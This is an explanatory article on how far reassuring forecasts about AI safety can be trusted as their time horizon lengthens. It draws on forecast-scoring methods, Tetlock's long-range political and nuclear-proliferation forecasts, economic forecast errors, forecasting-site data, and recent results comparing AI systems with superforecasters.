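# How quickly reassuring claims about AI safety lose reliability as the time horizon lengthens

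## What counts as a reassuring claim, and how can its reliability be measured?

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A reassuring claim is a statement that AI systems are, or will remain, safe enough over some period, even if the speaker never mentions a period. Examples include a developer calling a newly released model safe, a well-known scientist saying that AI will not get out of hand, and a panel of forecasters putting the risk of human extinction from AI this century below 1%.

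Reassuring claims are forecasts, even when they are worded in the present tense. "This model is safe" would be of little use if it did not cover the months after release, when people will still be using the model. A claim's horizon is the time between making it and the date by which somebody can judge it. "AI will not get out of hand" has no end date, and the figure for the century covers more than seventy years. Two claims that sound equally confident can differ in horizon by a factor of a hundred.

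*‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw "a 0% chance" that 2030 would bring the end of the world. That same autumn, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) chose the same year for his own reassurance in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Both claims have a horizon of three to four years, and Marcus does not extend his further because he thinks that superintelligent machines will presumably arrive eventually. Warnings can also have a time horizon. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

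Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, a claim to which he attached no date (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction, partly because present AI is not smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in the Korean news site iNews24). That reason is about AI in 2026, but his conclusion also covers all later years. To support the longer-term claim, LeCun argued that AI develops gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system can appear suddenly, but this argument is itself a long-range forecast.

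The figure for the century comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, gave a median 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The same group gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. "Under 1%" therefore fits their forecast for extinction but not for catastrophe, so a claim needs to state the harm as well as the date.

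### Five kinds of reassurance

Most reassuring claims about AI safety rely on one of five arguments: the system cannot cause the harm, the system will not cause it, safeguards would stop it, the developer will hold back if danger appears, or society will cope.

Three of the five have counterparts in engineering. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could use to justify releasing a system. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without supervision. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause one but claims that it consistently behaves as intended. In a control argument, the developer relies on the system's surroundings. For example, the system might be able to develop a weapon with free access to the internet, but monitoring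 prevents it. The paper also includes deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. The adviser must still have some reason to think the system safe, so deference adds no new obstacle and needs no separate place among the five.

Some of these arguments last longer than others. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers will probably begin with inability, the best established argument, and will have to turn to others if capabilities keep growing. Developers may then keep saying "our system is safe" from one year to the next for completely different reasons.

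The two remaining kinds concern people and institutions. One is a promise that developers will show restraint, such as Huang's maxim that companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Whether this promise holds depends on what managers do under commercial pressure, at a time nobody can predict. The other is a claim that society will cope. According to Hong, President Donald Trump said that existing criminal and civil law can handle concerns about AI. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly argued that humans would defend themselves and that regulation would reduce the risk.

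Speakers often make several kinds of reassuring claim at once. The newsletter essay *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (Gyges, 2026) argues that people can unplug today's AI, that AI largely does what people tell it to do, that companies now mostly monitor their systems, and that oversight works for airlines and power plants. Such a list is stronger than any single claim only if the claims can fail separately. Suppose three claims each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1%. If one cause, such as a sudden rise in AI ability, would defeat all three, that probability can be as high as 10%. A longer horizon allows more time for a common cause to arise.

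### Scoring a forecast

A claim can be scored only if it is clear what would count as failure. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) found that he could learn little from the track record of forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 that included no definition of a high-IQ machine. Forecasters rarely attached probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare their forecasts with. Even for the best-known exercises, he could find no sign that the organisers had ever checked the results. The claim "AI will not get out of hand" is similarly vague, with no probability attached and no simple method to compare it with.

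Once a claim names an event, a date and a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters would gain nothing by stating anything other than their real opinion. In its modern form for yes-or-no events it is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

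Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability of the event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2 because it counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately.

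The score mixes two abilities. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events that a forecaster rates at 10%, about one in ten should occur. To measure it, one groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's probability, fₖ, with the share of its events that occurred, oₖ, where nₖ is the number of forecasts in the group:

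calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A simple measure is a difference between two averages:

discrimination = (average f for events that happened) − (average f for events that did not)

Somebody who gives every event the same probability has a discrimination of zero, however well calibrated that probability is.

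Neither a low Brier score nor good calibration proves that a forecaster knows anything special, because some things are easy to predict. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather specialists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could follow, such as "no change" or the past frequency of the event:

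skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative figure means worse. Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts, which score 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Measured against that baseline, the forecaster's skill was 0.55.

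In an invented example, a developer claims that each of ten different harms will not happen. Each claim has 90% confidence, which implies a 10% probability of harm, and none has a date. Within a year, one of the harms occurs. The squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the nine other claims and 0.9² = 0.81 for the claim that failed, which gives an average of 0.09. The claims are calibrated, because one harm in ten occurred, as the developer's confidence implied. But they have zero skill, because a baseline that gave every harm the actual frequency of 10% would also score 0.09. They also have zero discrimination, because the developer rated the harm that occurred no more likely than the other nine.

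Two years later, the developer has changed neither the wording of the claims nor the 90%, but five of the ten harms have occurred. The score is now (5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.41. Using the actual frequency of 50% as the baseline gives a score of 0.25, so the skill is 1 − 0.41 ÷ 0.25 = −0.64.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal here:

| Baseline | Its score after one year | Skill of the ten claims | Its score after three years | Skill of the ten claims |
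|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.25 | −0.64 |
| No change (no harm ever occurs) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Actual frequency, known afterwards | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

A skill figure means little unless its baseline is stated. The developer still looks skilful after three years when compared with the rule that no harm ever occurs, because that rule did even worse. The actual frequency is a much harder baseline to beat. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) used all three baselines in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and noted that the actual frequency has an "unfair advantage", since nobody knows it beforehand.

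Part of the developer's poor score comes from how risk accumulates over time. If a harm has the same independent chance h of occurring each year, its chance of occurring within T years is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly risk, which grows to 63.4% over a century. A 10% yearly risk becomes 27% over three years, so a developer who meant 90% for one year should have said 73% for three. That would have lowered the score from 0.41 to 0.30, about two thirds of the way to the baseline's 0.25. Keeping the risk between now and 2100 below 1% requires an average yearly risk below roughly one in 7,400.

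*The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) defines the limit of a forecasting method as the first point where its error exceeds a tolerance fixed beforehand, or where its skill over a baseline drops below zero. For the ten claims, skill over a baseline that always forecasts 50% reaches exactly zero with the third failure. If the developer had named a date before that failure, the claims would have looked fairly reliable.

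A record of ten claims is weak evidence of calibration. If the real chance of each harm in the first year had been 25% rather than 10%, ten independent claims would still have shown one failure or none about a quarter of the time. Rare harms make this worse, because a forecaster who always says "no" gets a good Brier score on them, and it takes a large sample to distinguish that habit from skill. The score also treats false alarms and false reassurances as equal errors. The Joint Working Group accepts that deliberate overforecasting may be justified when missing an event would have very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport.

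### Untested is not the same as disproved

A record of forecasts can show that forecasters had skill, as superforecasters have on questions that resolve in less than a year, or that they were scored and showed none. It can also show that nobody has tested their skill.

People easily confuse the last two findings, as some readers did with Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts. The study scored mostly forecasts of one to five years. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. This showed a lack of skill on those questions at those horizons. Some readers concluded that forecasting beyond three to five years is futile, but Tetlock and colleagues reply that the study had "no data bearing directly on that controversy".

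The opposite mistake is to apply a good record to a horizon it doesn't cover. Muehlhauser points out that most forecasts in Tetlock's later project, which earned the superforecasters their reputation, had horizons of one to six months. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledge that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over periods like the one to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate may turn out to be excellent, but no score yet supports or undermines it, so a reader has to judge it by the arguments behind it.

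Claims about extinction are even harder to test, because they can be scored only if humanity survives. If it survives to 2031, Huang's 0% will get a perfect score of 0 and a 10% forecast will get 0.01, which is almost the same. No forecast of survival can ever be scored as wrong, so testing the people who make them requires scoring their forecasts of smaller harms with nearer dates.

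## How fast does accuracy fall over the first few years?

Most scored forecasts had horizons of less than a year. The best known come from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and colleagues that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports in a footnote to his article on long-range forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The chart plots accuracy against the number of days left before a question closed.

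The chart shows discrimination, measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters scored close to 0.5. Superforecasters scored well above that, and did roughly as well at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always right. Muehlhauser thinks the pattern is compatible with a fairly slow decline at longer horizons, though these data cannot show whether that is what happens.

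Most of the project's horizons were short, so the chart is based on less evidence at the far end. A question that stayed open for 90 days, for example, cannot supply a forecast made 375 days ahead. The results at 125 and 375 days therefore come from partly different questions, and the superforecasters' line could be level because the year-long questions were easier. Few of the executives and scientists who offer reassurance about AI have ever had their forecasts scored, so there is no basis yet for assuming that their accuracy follows the superforecasters' curve rather than that of ordinary forecasters.

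### From one year to five

Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, covers longer time horizons. Specialists made forecasts about some 60 countries, and many questions had a shorter and a longer version. One pair was about whether the largest party in the legislature would keep its position after the next election, or after the next two. Another was about whether economic growth would speed up over the next two years, or over the next five. This is a cleaner comparison than the Good Judgment chart because the subject stays the same while the date changes.

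Tetlock published the results in 2005, dividing the forecasts into short-term (one to two years) and long-term (usually three to five). He also compared specialists with "dilettantes", people forecasting outside their own field. In the table, lower calibration scores and higher discrimination scores are better. Tetlock's discrimination score is how much variation in outcomes the forecasts captured. It uses a different formula from the simple difference of averages but measures the same ability. The two columns in everyday units use conversions from his book.

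| Forecasters | Horizon | Calibration score | Typical gap between probability and frequency | Discrimination score | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1–2 years | 0.023 | 15 points | 0.027 | 16% |
| Experts | mostly 3–5 years | 0.026 | 16 points | 0.021 | 13% |
| Dilettantes | 1–2 years | 0.024 | 15 points | 0.023 | 14% |
| Dilettantes | mostly 3–5 years | 0.020 | 14 points | 0.021 | 13% |

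Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed when he first heard the claim. The experts' typical gap grew by about one percentage point, and the variation they captured, which would be zero for predictions no better than chance, fell by about a fifth.

The fall was small partly because there was little accuracy to lose. Even at one to two years, the experts' forecasts explained less than a fifth of the variation. The experts discriminated better than the dilettantes at short range but no better at three to five years, where the dilettantes were slightly better calibrated. These differences are small and may be noise. If they are real, a specialist's advantage over an informed outsider disappears before forecasting ability does, which is a problem for reassurances that rely on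 the speaker's standing in the field.

### Why errors grow slowly, and when they do not

Economic forecasts show more clearly how error grows with the time horizon, because forecasters predict the same quantity several quarters ahead and their errors can be measured in dollars. *Time Span of Forecasts and Predictive Accuracy* (Zarnowitz, 1967) examined five sets of forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) and industrial production from 1947 to 1963. One forecaster, labeled G, missed the change in GNP by an average of $5.7 billion at three months, $8.8 billion at six, $14.8 billion at twelve and $16.6 billion at eighteen. The average error at twelve months was 2.6 times the error at three months, so it grew more slowly than the forecast span.

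Some simple algebra explains the shape. The error over two periods is the sum of the errors in each, so its variance is

var(E₁ + E₂) = var(E₁) + var(E₂) + 2 cov(E₁, E₂)

If the errors in successive quarters are equally large and independent, the last term is zero and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of quarters, so it doubles over a year. If every quarter repeats the same mistake, the error quadruples. Forecaster G's errors fell between these two cases and were persistently optimistic.

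A forecaster's total error can grow slowly even while the ability to predict individual quarters falls quickly. Zarnowitz also split each forecast into the changes it implied for successive quarters. For industrial production, the correlation between G's predicted changes and the actual ones was 0.83 for the first quarter, 0.40 for the second, and between 0.18 and 0.33 for each of the next four. The other forecasters' figures are less regular, but for most of them the correlation was also highest for the nearest quarter. After about six months, G could predict little about any particular quarter. The total error stayed moderate because the economy usually kept growing, which made a forecast of growth roughly right.

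Such forecasts are least accurate when the economy changes direction. In periods that contained a turning point of the business cycle, a second forecaster's average error rose from $4.6 billion for the first quarter to $9.5 billion for the fourth. In periods without one, it fell from $5.2 billion to $3.6 billion. This comparison uses only nine rounds of forecasts, but G's errors were also larger around turning points in every quarter forecast. G made twenty forecasts for periods over which GNP fell, and predicted a rise in all of them.

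A reassurance about AI that assumes next year will resemble this one will probably look accurate for as long as the trend holds. Until the trend breaks, readers can learn almost nothing from that record about whether the forecaster could predict the break.

### When distant forecasts score better

Public forecasting websites offer far more data, which at first seem to contradict the evidence above. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav (2020) collected about 44,000 forecasts from PredictionBook and 48,000 from Metaculus, with horizons from one day to ten years. Both sites are used mostly by hobbyists. PredictionBook publishes each person's forecasts, while Metaculus publishes only a combined community forecast. niplav computed a Brier score for every forecast and compared it with the time left until the answer was known.

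Across all forecasts on Metaculus and PredictionBook, niplav found almost no relation between horizon and accuracy. The correlation between horizon and Brier score, where a higher score is worse, was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. When niplav compared whole questions, those that took longer to resolve had marginally better scores on both sites, though the difference on Metaculus could easily be chance. The expected pattern appeared only among forecasts on the same question, where later forecasts were generally more accurate.

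Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found the same oddity in a similar set of PredictionBook data. The average Brier score was 0.162 both for horizons under a year and for one to three years, then improved to 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 beyond five. Both writers suspect Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. On this explanation, any given question is harder to forecast further ahead, but people choose easier questions when they make long-range forecasts.

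Dillon's figures support this explanation. He calculated the score that forecasters would have earned if their stated probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, which depends only on how confident they were. It fell from 0.138 for questions less than a year away to 0.118 for those more than five years away, almost exactly in step with the actual scores. Forecasters were more confident on the distant questions, and their confidence was justified. He gives no baseline for each horizon, so we can't tell whether the improvement reflects skill. If only a fifth of the events more than five years away came true, always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16, not much worse than the forecasters' 0.140.

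Dillon found that Metaculus scores were slightly worse at longer horizons, going from 0.151 under a year to just under 0.17 beyond it. On both sites, events happened less often than people forecast, and this bias grew with the horizon. In his rough fit for PredictionBook, events given a 50% chance happened about 45% of the time at horizons under a year and 32% of the time beyond five years. The bias favours people who say a feared event will not happen, but it may only reflect the kind of event that hobbyists like to ask about.

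Attempts to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance failed because the results varied so widely with the choice of curve. Across all PredictionBook forecasts, niplav got 18 years by fitting one curve and 75 days by fitting another. For Metaculus, the estimates were 3.6 years and one day. The average estimate within single PredictionBook questions was either 123 years or about 10²¹ years.

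### The shrinking window

Later forecasts on the same question score better partly because forecasters have learned more and partly because of the question's wording. Most PredictionBook questions, and many in tournaments, ask whether something will happen by a given date, so each day that passes without the event leaves less time for it to happen.

Suppose that an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking a region within the next 365 days, with the same small chance on each day. A forecaster knows this rate and nothing else. With d days left and no earthquake so far, the correct forecast is

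q = 1 − 0.5^(d/365)

If the earthquake has already struck, the forecaster says 100% and is right. The average Brier score at that point is therefore the chance that no earthquake has struck yet, multiplied by q(1 − q):

| Days left | Forecast if no earthquake so far | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 365 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 180 | 29% | 0.145 |
| 90 | 16% | 0.079 |
| 30 | 6% | 0.028 |

The forecaster's score improves ninefold over eleven months, but the forecaster never becomes able to tell a dangerous day from a safe one, and tomorrow is exactly as hard to predict as a day next spring. A baseline that applied the same formula would earn the same scores, so the forecaster's skill relative to it is zero at every point. If the baseline stayed at 50% instead, the forecaster would appear steadily more skilful.

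The same effect must account for some of the rise at the near end of the Good Judgment chart. It will also make reassurances with a fixed date look more reliable than they are. If the hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not occurred yet) stays constant, someone who says that AI will cause no catastrophe before 2030 can grow more confident every year without learning anything about AI. If a developer instead says each January that the next twelve months will be safe, every claim covers a full year, so the series is a fairer test.

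### No single rate of decay

How steeply accuracy falls also depends on which questions the organisers choose. Forecasters asked whether the Sun will still exist would be almost perfectly accurate at both one year and ten, while forecasters asked about coin tosses would do no better than chance at either horizon. Accuracy would not fall in either case. Any decline therefore reflects both the forecasters' ability and the choice of questions, and organisers tend to want questions that are uncertain today and resolve soon enough to be interesting.

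A reader therefore can't apply a half-life to a claim about AI safety, but can compare the claim with similar questions on which forecasts have been scored. A claim that a company will still be testing its models next year is about a slow-moving habit, for which a forecast of "no change" usually does well. A claim that no model will acquire some dangerous ability within five years is closer to Zarnowitz's turning points, which forecasters predicted badly even when they were only months ahead.

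### AI systems as forecasters

A better test would put the same question with several dates and score every answer against a baseline. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing AI systems with people, comes close to this. Some of its questions, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's number, are based on public data series. Forecasters answer each of these for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and each has its own closing date.

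In ForecastBench's first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were by then statistically level with superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of equal accuracy found no significant difference (p = 0.41).

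Metaculus's tests with a fresh human team point the same way. Metaculus scores a team of the ten best AI systems against ten professional forecasters. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

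Some forecasters dispute what the ForecastBench result means. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, points out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. The institute accepts that its statistical method for comparing those forecasts with current ones grows less reliable with time. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, has changed his mind. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he likens AI systems' recent tournament successes to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. He works with an AI forecasting company himself. These objections concern whether AI systems have fully caught up with the best human forecasters, but the Metaculus results leave little doubt that they are close.

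All of this success is on short-range questions. The spring Metaculus questions opened from January to mid-April and resolved by May, so every forecast looked less than five months ahead. ForecastBench includes questions about dates ten years away, but forecasts can't be scored until those dates arrive. By mid-July, a system entered in May 2026 could have had results only for the 7-day and 30-day versions of the data questions. The superforecasters' one-year forecasts resolved in July 2025, and their three-year forecasts will not resolve until July 2027.

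Questions from markets do not fill the gap. Karger and colleagues provisionally score forecasts on open questions by how close they are to the crowd's latest forecast, so a system can do well for now on a question about 2030 by agreeing with what people think today. Even on resolved market questions, matching the market is about the best that AI systems have managed. *The Copier Line* (2026) analyzed 423,396 forecasts on such questions and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

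None of these comparisons measures how the skill of AI forecasters declines as the horizon lengthens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI systems at least as good as top humans on traditional questions and wants to know how that success declines on other kinds, including questions about AI progress. Good Judgment has called for a new contest with a range of horizons.

Such a contest will take years to produce useful results. The five-year forecasts from the first ForecastBench round can't be scored until 2029, and the ten-year forecasts can't be scored until 2034. Developers have long since replaced the models that made them, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers could instead test a current model on past events, but only if they could be sure that its training data ended before the outcomes were known. Karger and colleagues built their benchmark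 around future events because they did not trust developers' stated cut-off dates. An AI system that forecasts five safe years for AI therefore has no record at that horizon, although it has a good record over a few weeks or months.

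## Has anyone shown skill at ten years or more?

People have shown skill at 10 and 25 years, but only on a narrow set of questions. The evidence comes from a side exercise in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and his colleagues asked for long-range forecasts only sporadically because they expected little from them, and the results surprised them.

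In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, including Pakistan, Brazil and Sweden, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list and also answered 40 questions about whether national borders would change. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their careers. The 1988 group had four proliferation specialists, and the 1997 group had eleven, as well as nine specialists on borders.

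By 2022, three countries on the lists had declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions had ended in a change, including a secession from Sudan and a shift in the border between Russia and Ukraine. The table compares the forecasters with the baseline that is hardest to beat, the actual frequency of change over each period. The skill figures are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

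| Forecasters | Horizon | Share of cases that changed | Brier score | Baseline's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Proliferation specialists | 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Proliferation specialists | 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Non-specialists on proliferation | 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.50 |
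| Non-specialists on proliferation | 10 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Non-specialists on proliferation | 25 years | 12% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| All forecasters on borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| All forecasters on borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| All forecasters on borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The five-year results on nuclear proliferation are weak evidence for or against skill. Only one event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, fell within five years of a forecast, and a skill score of up to about 0.35 for the specialists could be lost to rounding. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists clearly beat the baseline. On border changes, specialists did no better than other forecasters, and by 25 years the forecasters had lost most of their advantage over the baseline.

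### Why error can rise while skill does not fall

The proliferation specialists' Brier score more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, so by that measure they became less accurate. Their skill still rose, because the baseline's score worsened even faster. If a share p of cases changes, a forecaster who gives every case the probability p scores p(1 − p). That is about 0.02 when 2% of cases change and about 0.10 when 12% do. Over five years, so few cases changed that anyone who said "no" nearly everywhere did well, and knowledge could add little. Over 25 years, more cases changed, so a knowledgeable forecaster had more opportunity to improve on the baseline.

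Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which depends only on the events, and resolution is another name for Tetlock's discrimination score. Skill against the actual frequency is then

skill = (resolution − calibration error) ÷ uncertainty

With all horizons pooled, this gives (0.046 − 0.002) ÷ 0.078 = 0.56 for the proliferation specialists and (0.023 − 0.003) ÷ 0.076 = 0.26 for the non-specialists. Both groups were well calibrated, and their scores differed almost entirely because the specialists were better at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. At 25 years, the proliferation specialists had given an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to events that did not. That 63-point gap was slightly wider than their gap at five years. Border specialists had a gap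 of only 23 points at 25 years.

A longer horizon therefore reduces skill only when uncertainty grows faster than the forecasters' ability to sort the cases. That happened to forecasts about borders between the 10-year and 25-year horizons, but specialists forecasting proliferation still showed half the available skill at the longest horizon.

This conclusion rests on only three countries. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists with non-specialists across 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon, but the ten in which the country went nuclear all involve India, Pakistan or North Korea. The specialists could have been lucky, or any attentive newspaper reader could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. The researchers tested the second possibility by looking only at hard cases, and specialists still did better when these were the three countries that went nuclear. That test alone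 would favour anybody who gave high probabilities to everything, but the specialists also gave lower probabilities than the non-specialists to countries that did not go nuclear. Their advantage grew slightly when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb.

Averaging people's forecasts also helped, most of all at 25 years. In most comparisons, the average beat most of the individual forecasters who contributed to it. This is a reason to give less weight to a long-range reassurance from one prominent person, even a well-informed one.

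### How often "probably not" was wrong

A reassurance about AI is usually a forecast that something will not happen, so the closest match in these data is a forecast below 50%. On proliferation, the event happened after 2% of such forecasts by specialists (18 of 792) and 4% of those by non-specialists. On borders, the figures were 9% for specialists and 10% for non-specialists. Answering "no" to every question would have been wrong about 8% of the time on proliferation and 15% on borders.

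These rates are low partly because the events were rare. A forecaster can be right in 98% of reassurances and still miss a quarter of the events, which would matter to a government preparing for new nuclear powers. Of the 75 forecasts that specialists made about cases that did occur, 18 (24%) gave a probability below 50%. For non-specialists the share was 41%, and on borders it was more than half.

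Forecasts above 50%, which resemble warnings, failed far more often than reassurances. The event did not happen after 23% of the proliferation specialists' warnings and 45% of the non-specialists'. When an event is rare, a reassurance is usually right because the event usually doesn't happen, but a correct warning requires identifying the exceptional case. The higher failure rate therefore does not mean that the people who gave warnings understood less.

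The published failure rates combine all three horizons, so we can't tell from them how quickly "probably not" becomes unreliable. The frequencies of change give some idea, since a blanket "no" on borders would have failed 10% of the time over five years and 23% over 25. Forecasters only partly allowed for this. On average, they raised their estimates by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 between 10 and 25. Most of those who put the risk at 10% or more for the first five years raised it for longer horizons by less than a constant yearly risk would imply. Proliferation specialists came closest to getting this right.

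### Looking 50 and 100 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues also extended the decline in accuracy beyond the data. They fitted what statisticians call a log-logistic curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years:

Brier score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^−β)

The positive parameters α and β set how soon and how steeply the error rises from 0 towards 1. On this curve, proliferation specialists would still do comfortably better than 50–50 guessing after a century, while border forecasters would be doing no better than guessing just after 50 years.

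The projection is weak because it uses a comparison with 50–50 guessing, which scores 0.25 and is easy to beat when events are rare. At 25 years, the border forecasters had a skill of 0.40 against a 50–50 guess but only 0.12 against the actual frequency. Forecasting 0% for every border would also have beaten the guess, with a score of 0.23. A projected score below 0.25 a hundred years out therefore doesn't imply skill. The curve also depends on accuracy continuing to decline as it did between 1988 and 2022, and the researchers expect the curve to fail if the underlying risks change.

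One question in the 1997 exercise does run to a full century. The researchers asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists gave average chances of 5% and 11% for the two nearer dates, against 13% and 18% from non-specialists. No such war occurred by 2022, so the specialists scored better. The researchers then worked out what the scores would have been if a war had broken out:

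| Course of events | Specialists' Brier score | Non-specialists' Brier score | More accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war, 1997–2022 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Specialists |
| Nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | Non-specialists |
| Nuclear war between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | Non-specialists |

One war would have reversed the ranking without changing what anyone knew or forecast in 1997. The absence of a war is also weak evidence about which group judged the risk better, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been about a 28% chance of no war in those 25 years.

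For questions like this, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) if an event with stated probability f happens. The Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no limit and is infinite if a forecaster says 0% and the event happens. This gives forecasters a stronger reason not to round a small chance of catastrophe down to zero, but the logarithmic score cannot extract more information from a single peaceful quarter-century.

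At the longest horizons the two groups barely disagreed. Specialists put the chance of nuclear use at 29% within 50 years and 40% within a century, and non-specialists said 30% and 42%. A reader who trusted the specialists because of their record on proliferation would reach almost the same estimate for 2097 as one who relied on the non-specialists.

### Why older forecasts teach so little

Before these results appeared, Muehlhauser had searched for a track record in earlier long-range forecasts and listed seven reasons why he could learn little from them. Three were vague wording, missing probabilities and the lack of a baseline. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two sources that researchers found for the true figure disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.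 Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since no one planned to check their work. When one method did better than another, the design of the exercise seldom let anyone find out why. Finally, old forecasts may not resemble the ones a reader cares about. For example, his colleagues had to forecast some events that had never happened before.

The proliferation forecasts avoid most of these problems because they had clear questions, stated probabilities and a baseline. The forecasters had weak incentives, since they were anonymous and in a hurry. The most serious remaining doubt for anyone who wants to apply the results to AI is whether they are relevant.

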